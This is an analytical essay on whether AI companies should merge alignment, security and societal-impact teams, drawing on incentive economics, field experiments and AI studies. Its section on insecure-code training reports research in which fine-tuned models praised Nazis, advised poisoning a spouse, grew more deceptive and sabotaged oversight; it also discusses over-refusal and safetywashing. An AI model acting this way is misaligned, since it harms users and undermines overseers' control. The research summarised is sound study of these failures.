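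An employer can also protect a poorly measured task without rewarding it, by restricting the work that competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that many rigid bureaucratic rules are a sensible response to poor measurement. An AI company could forbid managers from moving bias researchers onto security emergencies, or reserve two days of those researchers' week for bias research. Such rules are crude, but the company can enforce them without knowing how to measure success.

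### Which tasks belong in one job

Holmstrom and Milgrom next consider an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. They find that only one worker should be responsible for each task. Rewarding a worker for a task makes their pay depend partly on luck, and if two workers share the task, the employer has to compensate both for that risk. They also find that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should get the rest. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks.

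Under this rule, an AI company would put alignment and societal impact together in one team with weak bonuses, because both are hard to measure. Security would go in another team with strong bonuses, because defence against break-ins is fairly easy to measure. Misuse could go in either. This partial bundling is surprising because it would group people who study deceptive models with people who study copywriters' incomes.

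A company shouldn't follow that advice literally, because the model treats workers as identical and so leaves out expertise. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves say that it "caricatures the problem". It assumes that an employer can separate any task from any other, which is often untrue of speed and quality. It also treats all tasks as equal substitutes, so it can't represent any benefit from combining tasks that complement each other. They add that when tasks are large and differ in size, the need to give people similar workloads may reverse some of the conclusions.

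Later theorists added reasons that don't depend on measurement. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) review them, covering conflicts between tasks, "missions" and the best way to group tasks. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) summarises one approach in that review as keeping conflicting tasks out of the same job. Tasks can conflict even if there is plenty of time for both, because success at one undoes success at the other. The earlier disagreement between alignment and security staff over publishing a model's flaws is one such conflict. A person responsible for both aims has little reason to argue hard for either, because a strong case for publishing makes their own work on secrecy look worse. If each side has its own advocate, the decision-maker is more likely to hear both cases.

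Many people work for their reputation as much as for a bonus. *The economics of career concerns, part II* applies this idea to officials in government agencies. In its model, officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are uncertain which ones the agency actually pursues. Specialisation strengthens the officials' incentives.

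In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a label matters only if it changes people's tasks or rewards. But if future employers can't tell whether a member of the "safety team" worked on fraud, alignment or election policy, that person may get less credit for doing any of them well. This is probably the best theoretical argument against a shared name in particular. More specific job titles could fix the problem without changing who reports to whom.

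Economists don't all agree that responsibility should be undivided. In Corts's model (*Teams versus individual accountability*, 2007), making workers jointly accountable can be best when multitask problems are severe or when risk matters little. Having several people share a poorly measured task can also be best, contrary to Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. So a company that makes three groups jointly answerable for its AI models' effects on society isn't necessarily making an elementary mistake.

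### One team with many goals

All of these models assume that people can weigh their tasks against each other. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, study managers who can't. The paper examines whether an organisation gets stuck when it pursues many goals at once, even if its members all want the same things and nobody shirks.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated an organisation that makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, spread over four departments. Each decision affects every goal by a random amount between 0 and 1. In each round, a department tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if it improves performance on at least one goal without worsening any other. They ran the simulation 250 times, for 250 rounds each, and averaged the results.

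An organisation started at a performance of about 0.5. It reached about 0.66 with one goal and about 0.58 with two, but made no progress with eight.

When decisions don't affect one another, simple arithmetic explains why an organisation that only accepts changes that improve all eight goals usually freezes. A random change has an even chance of improving any one goal, so it improves all eight only once in 256 cases. The organisation has 24 decisions to try, and about nine times out of ten none of them passes. With three goals, a change passes one time in eight, and the same arithmetic gives a final performance of about 0.54. Three goals would therefore slow an organisation down considerably without freezing it. But "security", "alignment" and "societal impact" each contain several goals, and a team that had to avoid getting worse on bias, privacy, sycophancy and resistance to attack would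 be closer to freezing.

Ethiraj and Levinthal tried three remedies. The organisation could pursue one goal and ignore the rest, give each department its own goals, or pursue one goal at a time and switch periodically. All three worked better than pursuing every goal at once. With four goals, the remedies worked about equally well, but with eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best because every goal had someone working on it.

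Dividing the goals worked less well when the departments' decisions strongly affected one another, because each department kept undoing the others' progress. This is a serious limitation for AI companies, where several teams may want to change the same model. For example, if an alignment team retrains a model to follow instructions more faithfully, the model may also become more likely to follow harmful ones, which would set back the misuse team's work.

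When progress on one goal tended to worsen the others, pursuing a single goal did harm, and switching between goals worked better. However, performance dropped sharply at the first switch, mostly because the organisation lost some of what it had gained on the previous goal. A company that makes bias its priority one year and security the next could expect a similar drop.

The freeze depends on the assumption that managers never accept a loss on one goal for a gain on another. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that the problem becomes trivial if managers can combine all goals into one number. This is a point in favour of a single safety score, which would let a company accept a small loss on one goal for a large gain on another. But the company could also accept large losses, as in the earlier example of a model with a steady average and worsening bias. Separate minimum scores are a reasonable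 compromise, since they allow small losses as long as no goal falls below its minimum.

Giving all managers the full set of objectives, instead of dividing the objectives among them, can have a benefit that Strategic Management Society's *Moving from purpose to objectives to performance* calls the "common purpose advantage". The article describes a more recent computer model that compares the two approaches. Its co-author Munro-Clark says that conventional wisdom favours a single objective per manager, to avoid overloading people, and that the researchers wondered when collective pursuit might do better.

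Simulations like these can show that a mechanism is possible, but their numbers are invented. We need to look at workplaces for evidence of how people respond to competing tasks.

### A bonus experiment in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the most basic prediction, that people who are paid for one part of their work will neglect another. They ran the experiment in five firms in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers, who didn't know they were in an experiment, did simple manual jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clocks.

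These jobs suited the test because the factories recorded how much each worker produced but hardly checked the quality. Managers inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't record who had made them, so workers had every reason to think that nobody could see the quality of their work. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to examine every item and count each worker's mistakes.

After a baseline period of several hours, half the workers in each session got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The others got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next period, usually the following day, the groups swapped. An average worker could reach the target, but with difficulty, and the bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay.

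The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% compared with the encouraging letter alone, but it also raised the defect rate by an estimated 72.4%. The letter alone increased output by about 9% over the baseline with no significant rise in the estimated defect rate. The workers could evidently produce somewhat more without becoming careless, but became careless when the bonus gave them a financial reason to hurry.

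The 72.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Defects were rare, and the simple average rose by a third, from 1.2% under the letter to 1.6% under the bonus. The larger estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record. They report that the results hold when they change that number, and are qualitatively similar when they use the defect rate itself. Even so, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

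The factories also gained overall, because the increase in output more than made up for the extra defects. The bonus was a good idea if a faulty clock only means one fewer clock to sell. Harm from AI is often different, because a person harmed by a biased decision gets nothing from the company's improved security.

The effect depended on how the workers were normally paid. Among those on a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among those already on piece rates (a set amount per item), output rose by only 3.7% and the defect rate did not change significantly. The published version by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise finds a significant trade-off only among workers on flat pay. The researchers argue that people on piece rates were already working close to their limits, so an extra bonus changed little. This is plausible, but the researchers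 didn't assign the normal pay schemes at random, and the two groups worked in different factories on different tasks.

AI safety staff usually earn salaries, so they more closely resemble the workers on fixed wages. If the analogy holds, a strong new reward for one aim is most likely to cause neglect of other aims at companies that had no such rewards before. A company that introduces its first bonus for stopping attacks should therefore monitor the same people's other work.

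Other field studies have often found little or no such neglect. Hong and colleagues suspect that employers in those studies could see the quality of the work even though they didn't pay for it. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity didn't reduce it. They also cite an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees to submit reports on time. The referees did so, and their signed recommendations to the editor were no worse, but their anonymous reports to authors got slightly shorter.

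For AI companies, this may be the most useful result in the research on multitasking. Even if a company can't reward work on societal impact because it has no good measure of success, it can still publish what the team did, what it found and which of its recommendations the company rejected. If people read the published account, it might prevent some of the neglect with little effort.

Hong and colleagues confirmed that rewarding one task can harm another within a job. Their experiment can't show whether splitting up jobs would help, because it did not compare joint jobs with separate ones. Every worker was responsible for both speed and quality throughout, and an employer could hardly make anyone but the packer responsible for packing a clock carefully.

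### Multiple objectives in French manufacturing

Whole companies also seem to do worse when they pursue several goals. In *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, Obloj and Sengul (2020) used an unusual dataset that recorded both the objectives and the performance of French manufacturers. They tested whether a firm does better on a measure when it makes that measure an objective, and whether it does worse on it the more other objectives it has.

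The data supported both predictions overall and for most individual objectives. The two predictions have opposite implications for bundling. If bias becomes an official objective only because it falls under "safety", it should benefit from that status, but each objective the company adds to the list should make progress on bias a little harder. A short list that includes bias is therefore better for bias than a long one, and either may be better than leaving it out, depending on the size of the two effects.

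This is a study of what firms chose to do, so it can't establish cause as well as the factory experiment can. A firm might adopt more objectives because it is already in trouble, and perform badly for the same reason. Manufacturers also have relatively good measures of much of what they care about, but an AI company can make "societal impact" an objective without knowing what would count as improvement.

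How much multiple goals hurt a firm also depends on how it is organised. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, firms with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay are hurt less, while firms that rely on information technology for coordination are hurt more.

The finding about performance pay can be reconciled with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep bonuses weak when important work is hard to measure, if the firms could measure most of what they wanted. Performance pay would then keep people's attention on all the goals, not only those that are easy to measure. An AI company that adopted performance pay but measured only its security work would be more like the Chinese factories.

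The same article offers a rule for choosing a structure, based on research into companies that pursue both profit and social benefit. Such companies should integrate when one activity creates both kinds of value, and use specialised units when the two come from separate activities that need different skills. Applied to AI safety, this rule would favour bundling particular activities rather than whole departments. Testing a chatbot before release can reveal misuse, misalignment and bias in the same set of conversations, so a joint testing team makes sense. Protecting model weights from theft and studying the effects of AI on employment share almost no activities, so neither seems likely to gain from a shared manager.

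### The Coast Guard's move to Homeland Security

The US Coast Guard is a closer parallel to a merged safety unit. It rescues people at sea, enforces fishing rules and guards ports, and in 2003 it moved from the Department of Transportation to the new Department of Homeland Security. The new department would presumably prioritize security, so the theory predicts that port patrols would get more hours and rescue and fisheries work would get fewer.

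Simply comparing hours before and after the move can't test this prediction, because the terrorist attacks of September 2001, about a year and a half before the move, gave the Coast Guard an urgent reason to patrol ports whichever department it belonged to. A fairer test would compare three periods: before the attacks, between the attacks and the move, and after the move. A shift in the middle period can't be an effect of the new department. A further shift after 2003 might be, although new laws, new ships and a larger budget could also explain it.

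Hours are also a poor measure of results. A drop in search and rescue hours may mean that more people drown, or that better radios let crews find boats faster. Extra patrol hours may bring no benefit if nobody was planning to attack the ports they cover. For rescues, we can at least count how many people in distress survived. Attacks on ports are so rare that years without one provide little evidence that patrols work, and the same problem applies to efforts to prevent the worst alignment failures.

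## Tests on AI models: do the aims support or undercut each other?

Researchers can train a model to do better or worse on one aim and then measure what happens to the others. If the aims usually rise and fall together, people who work on one have a practical reason to work closely with those who work on the rest. These tests only cover what the model does, such as writing insecure code, deceiving users or repeating stereotypes. They don't measure how well model weights are protected from thieves or how AI affects jobs.

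### Training on insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident that training a model on insecure code can also damage its alignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw.

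The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised the Nazis, said AI should rule the world, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to poison him. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on one set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers fixed the larger set in advance but chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure afterwards, because the answers were interesting.

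*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also describes the experiment's comparison models. Some were trained on secure code written in reply to the same requests. Others were trained on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The researchers suspected that the implied intention mattered, since an assistant that secretly puts flaws into someone's code looks malicious, while one that gives a teacher examples does not.

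The researchers also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. According to Quanta Magazine, these models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the code-trained model, which refused to provide a recipe for napalm. So a model can be easy to misuse without being misaligned in this sense, and vice versa.

Insecure code can affect bias too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models anyone can download) on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

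(rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

After training on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but their average shift on discrimination was 0.18. A shift of that size would, for example, raise a model's rate of discriminatory answers from 10% to about 26%. The usual single score would not have shown this change.

### How far the effect reaches

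Insecure code is one of many causes of broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. The researchers also found the effect with reinforcement learning, where a model gets a reward for each answer but no example to copy.

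More realistic training gave weaker results. Training on text written by people made a model broadly misaligned only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become generally malicious, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

The effect of insecure code also varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

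The newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested changed least. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of 0.079, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. This is encouraging, but Qwen's result may be an artefact, because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Gemma's shift was also uneven, at 0.425 on deception and 0.014 on discrimination.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues analyzed GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates it into many simpler features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, narrow training activates a villainous persona that the model could already produce. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits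 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with interventions on a persona extracted before any misaligned model existed.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general switch to an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. After training, closer questions tended to get more malicious answers, and the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 settings. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut the effect by about half. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise suggests that the effect is brittle. Misaligned models seemed to recover after very few good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

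This dispute affects how closely the teams need to work together. If a persona is responsible, a serious fault in any training data could damage every aim, so each team has a stake in the others' data. If similarity is responsible, a fault in coding data mainly threatens behaviour in similar contexts, and a few targeted checks might be enough.

Repairs can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples restored a misaligned model. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard tests, yet gave them 22.3% of the time when the questions resembled the insecure training data. Even after training on the legitimate-purpose data, which had looked harmless in the original study, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time under similar conditions.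 An alignment tester who doesn't know what was in the coding data could easily miss this misalignment.

All of these experiments deliberately made a model worse. They show that damage to one aim can spread to another, but not that improvement can. The models trained on secure code stayed aligned, but they had almost no room to become more aligned. Studies of ordinary safety training test whether progress on one aim helps the others, and their results are much less encouraging.

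### What ordinary training does to the other aims

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five properties of four small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and was then the usual way to align chatbots. The training data came from Anthropic and was meant to make models helpful and harmless. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters.

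| Property | Test | Average result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising that an act is wrong | Missed cases fell from 57% to about 39% |
| Toxicity | Continuing a text without abuse | No clear change |
| Bias | Rejecting stereotypes | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% |
| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions | Accuracy fell by 25% |
| Privacy | Keeping a secret the user has told it | Leaks rose by 12% |

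The design of the tests may explain part of what looks like a severe trade-off between ethics and bias. The bias test asked whether the model agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements, so "yes" was always the biased answer. "Yes" was always the correct answer on the ethics test, which asked whether 983 wrongful acts were against human morality. A model that had become more likely to say yes would therefore do better on ethics and worse on bias, even if its values had not changed. The researchers suspected that the training had made the models sycophantic, which would explain the rise in bias and perhaps the leaks.

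If so, this was one alignment failure that showed up under several headings. A bias specialist who retrained the model to reject those 1,152 statements might not have found the cause. This is a reason for specialists to compare results, though the evidence comes from small models several years old. Comparable before-and-after measurements of privacy in current models are hard to find.

Newer studies have focused on refusals. Training models to refuse harmful requests protects against misuse but also makes them refuse harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained this way. The share of attacks they withstood rose to over 90%, but the share of harmless requests they refused because the requests looked harmful also rose, to over 20%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this side effect to innocent phrases in the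 harmful training examples, which the model also learns to treat as warning signs.

Such refusals can become a societal-impact problem if they fall mainly on certain subjects or groups. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tests 26 models on questions about culture. In one model, OLMo-32B, refusals rose with each stage of alignment training, while the answers it did give became more accurate. The model evidently still had the knowledge, but users could get less of it. The training recipe predicted this pattern better than model size did.

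Truthfulness can also conflict with refusal training. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) traces the conflict to an overlap between the model's internal features for truthfulness and for refusal, so changing one set disturbs the other. The researchers separated the two sets and protected the refusal features during further training. This kept the model safe without making it invent more facts. The method in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* also achieved a better balance than earlier methods. So at least some of these trade-offs come from crude training methods and may shrink as the methods improve.

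The side effects of reducing bias are harder to predict. *SteeringSafety* (2025) adjusted the internal activity of three models to change one property at a time, then measured the rest. Changing refusal affected many other properties. Attempts to reduce bias often had little effect on it but changed how often two of the models invented facts, and reducing one type of bias sometimes increased another. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and property, so a company has to test its own model to find out whether reducing bias conflicts with preventing misuse.

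Current methods also seem unable to achieve every aim at once. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusal on three models. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, that didn't reduce general ability and that developers could correct with small edits, but no method achieved all three.

These findings are a good reason to measure the aims together. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on resisting misuse, and evaluators will see the problem only if they also count needless refusals. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, therefore measures both harmful compliance and needless refusal.

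### When a better safety score only means a more capable model

Sometimes several safety scores rise together simply because the model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. It defines safetywashing as presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected results from 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark's results to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most between models. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 results.

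Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, so the most capable model is also the safest on that benchmark, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed. They called anything below 0.4 low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

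| Aim | Benchmark | A higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Alignment | TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Alignment | Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Societal impact | CrowS-Pairs | Fewer stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Societal impact | Discrim-Eval | More equal decisions on loans, scholarships and so on | 0.33 |
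| Security (misuse) | Human Jailbreaks | Fewer users get past refusals | −0.31 |
| Security (misuse) | WMDP, biology part | Less knowledge that helps make weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose strongly with capability. More capable models gave answers people liked better and repeated fewer misconceptions, but they were also more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon. Bias had little correlation with capability.

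Even two measures of the same property can behave differently. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds something to the error in confidence. For a model that always states the same confidence, it is

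(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but claims only 85% confidence is worse calibrated, yet gets a much better score of about 0.06. A company could switch from the first model to the second and announce that its model had become better at judging its own uncertainty, when the opposite was true.

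A broad label makes this kind of claim easier to make. If a company says its larger model is "safer" because it repeats fewer misconceptions, that is true of one thing "safety" covers. But readers may think the claim also covers resistance to misuse, which probably hasn't improved, and sycophancy, which may be worse. Saying that the model "answers more questions correctly" would be much less likely to mislead them.

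The label "bias" can mislead in the same way on a smaller scale. The BBQ benchmark has two sets of questions. In one, the text leaves the answer open, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. In the other, the text contains the answer, so the questions mostly test reading. Scores on the reading questions correlated with capability at 0.77, compared with −0.37 for the open questions. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the reading questions as evidence of safety.

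Grouping research in one department can have a similar effect to grouping it under one name. Ren and colleagues observe that people tend to count research as safety research if a safety team publishes it, even when they would see the same paper from another team as ordinary capability work. A company that wants to show a large investment in safety could therefore move a capability project into its safety department.

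They propose defining AI safety research as work on goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. This definition is stricter than the broad one that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. It is more useful for deciding where to spend money, since a problem that larger models will solve anyway doesn't need its own team. But it would be a poor test of whether a product is safe to release, because a model that gives wrong medical advice is dangerous even if the next version will fix it.

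The correlations compare different models, and the companies that build the most capable models may also put the most work into safety training, which would raise both scores. This can't fully explain the correlations, since TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.70 even among base models, which have not had chat training. Still, the earlier RLHF study found that preference training lowered the TruthfulQA scores of individual models, so a score can rise from one generation of models to the next even if this training lowers it in each model.

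Evidence on newer models is thinner. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three covered enough models to compare, and these ranked the same 18 models differently. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the researchers could not detect a link between any of the three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. This is some evidence that the scores don't simply track agents' competence, though 18 models are too few to rule out a modest link.

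One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, had a more basic flaw. A program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have scored higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe from unsafe cases to some degree. The audit also found that, among seven models, those that did well on R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. The correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 among 18 models. Several of the trade-offs between refusal, truthfulness and bias come from only two or three models, so some of them may also disappear when more models are tested.

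### Linked results and separate teams

If further experiments proved that insecure training code makes models more biased, a company would need to test for bias whenever it changed its coding data, but its bias researchers wouldn't have to report to the head of security. Car makers face a similar problem because a heavier frame protects passengers but increases fuel use. They can measure both effects on every prototype and still employ crash engineers and engine designers in different departments.

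Trade-offs between the aims don't show whether one team should be responsible for both, either. If training against misuse makes a model refuse harmless questions about some cultures, somebody has to decide how many of those refusals are acceptable. That could be one manager responsible for both aims, or an executive who hears from a separate advocate for each.

Whether tasks are economic substitutes or complements also depends on the staff's work, not on the model's scores. Insecure code and malicious answers may share a cause inside a model, but finding software flaws and studying deception take different skills.

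## What companies publish and measure

Research papers and model reports are the most public record of what safety staff at AI companies work on. If one aim crowds out another, papers on bias might become rarer while papers on alignment or security become more common. Papers on bias and alignment have roughly followed this pattern. But a company can stop publishing work it still does, so crowding out is only one possible explanation.

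### What companies write papers about

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

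A language model then sorted each of these papers into exactly one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, ethics and bias, privacy and security, interpretability, agent safety, policy and governance, and risks after release. For most counts, the researchers split credit for a joint paper by each company's share of its authors, so a company with two of four authors got credit for half a paper.

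By this measure, about 16% of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. So companies didn't neglect safety as a whole. Their papers on alignment and on testing increased markedly, while papers on policy and on risks after release stayed rare. Work on bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now give it attention.

"Only" is too strong, because the researchers left out system cards, where companies publish many of their bias tests. Some of the decline may also come from a change of label. Each paper could have only one category, and several papers on sycophancy ended up under alignment. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be fixed before release. A language model could easily classify a paper written in those terms as alignment.

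The researchers also searched all the generative AI papers, not just those about safety, for keywords on eight high-stakes topics. They found 67 corporate papers (4% of the companies' total) and 217 academic ones (6%). Dividing the count for each topic by the total number of papers shows which topics account for the gap.

| Topic | Corporate papers per 1,000 | Academic papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
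| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 16 | 8 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies lag behind universities almost entirely in research on medicine, misinformation and finance. On several other topics, both publish about equally little. Companies write about hallucinations twice as often as universities do, presumably because false answers make a product worse. This looks more like a preference for commercially useful research than a general neglect of harm to users.

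The 4% is also a poor measure of work on societal impact. The keywords include "phishing", a misuse problem, and "reward-hacking", an alignment problem. A paper on job losses would count only if it contained one of the keywords.

### How far apart safety and ethics researchers work

The balance between safety and ethics has also changed in AI research as a whole. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking that of ethics.

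This may not be crowding out, since the number of papers at these conferences nearly tripled over the same period. The three conferences devoted to ethics grew slightly faster than the rest, from 138 papers in 2020 to 459 in 2025, so safety research evidently didn't shrink them. Ethics research at the general conferences may have fared worse.

Direct harms to society come up in 78% of the ethics papers that Silva classified, but in only 11% of the safety papers. Much of this difference follows from the definitions. Silva assigned each paper to one class, and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and privacy loss, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. More surprisingly, only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, though a paper on preventing abusive output could easily do so. But the classification used only titles and abstracts, so some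 papers may discuss race in the main text.

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, either safety or ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. They labelled a paper "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if it contained keywords from only the safety list or only the ethics list. Only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both.

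The separation is real, but some of the results exaggerate it. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had at least touched on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The difference is noticeable but too small to suggest two isolated communities.

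They also warn that the links between the camps depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from how a few prolific authors connect any research network and is not specific to safety and ethics.

A company that puts both groups in one team may be hiring people who have rarely worked together. They could learn useful new methods from each other or spend months arguing about what counts as evidence. Co-authorship data can't show which is more likely, because it doesn't measure how joint teams perform. The study also excludes companies' own technical reports, where much of their testing appears.

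### What developers report when they release a model

Many developers publish a report, such as a system card, with each new model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined such reports for 186 models, along with 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

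For each subject, a report got a score from 0 to 3. It got 0 if it contained no evaluation and 1 for a vague statement, such as that the model can exhibit bias. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, such as a bare benchmark score, and 3 if readers could understand how the developer had done the test and what the result meant. The researchers used looser criteria for costs, where details such as the type of chip could earn a point.

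These scores measure how much a developer discloses, not how well its model behaves, so a detailed report on a severely biased model would get a 3.

First-party reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because their reports get a zero for every subject they leave out, while an outsider's paper on bias exists only because somebody chose to study bias. Even so, two thirds of release reports had no evaluation of bias, and more than four fifths had none of privacy.

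Reuel and colleagues give average scores by quarter. Weighting each quarter by its number of models produces these yearly averages:

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, first three quarters (47) | Share of all reports scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 67% |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unequal performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 65% |
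| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 59% |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 83% |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 54% |
| Labour conditions | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 92% |

Reporting on societal impact declined unevenly. Environmental reporting collapsed, and reporting on bias fell by about 40%. There was little reporting on privacy to begin with, and reporting on sensitive content stayed fairly steady.

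Part of the fall could come from new developers who never reported much. xAI, for instance, scored zero on every subject for all three of its models. But reporting also declined within companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, then mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

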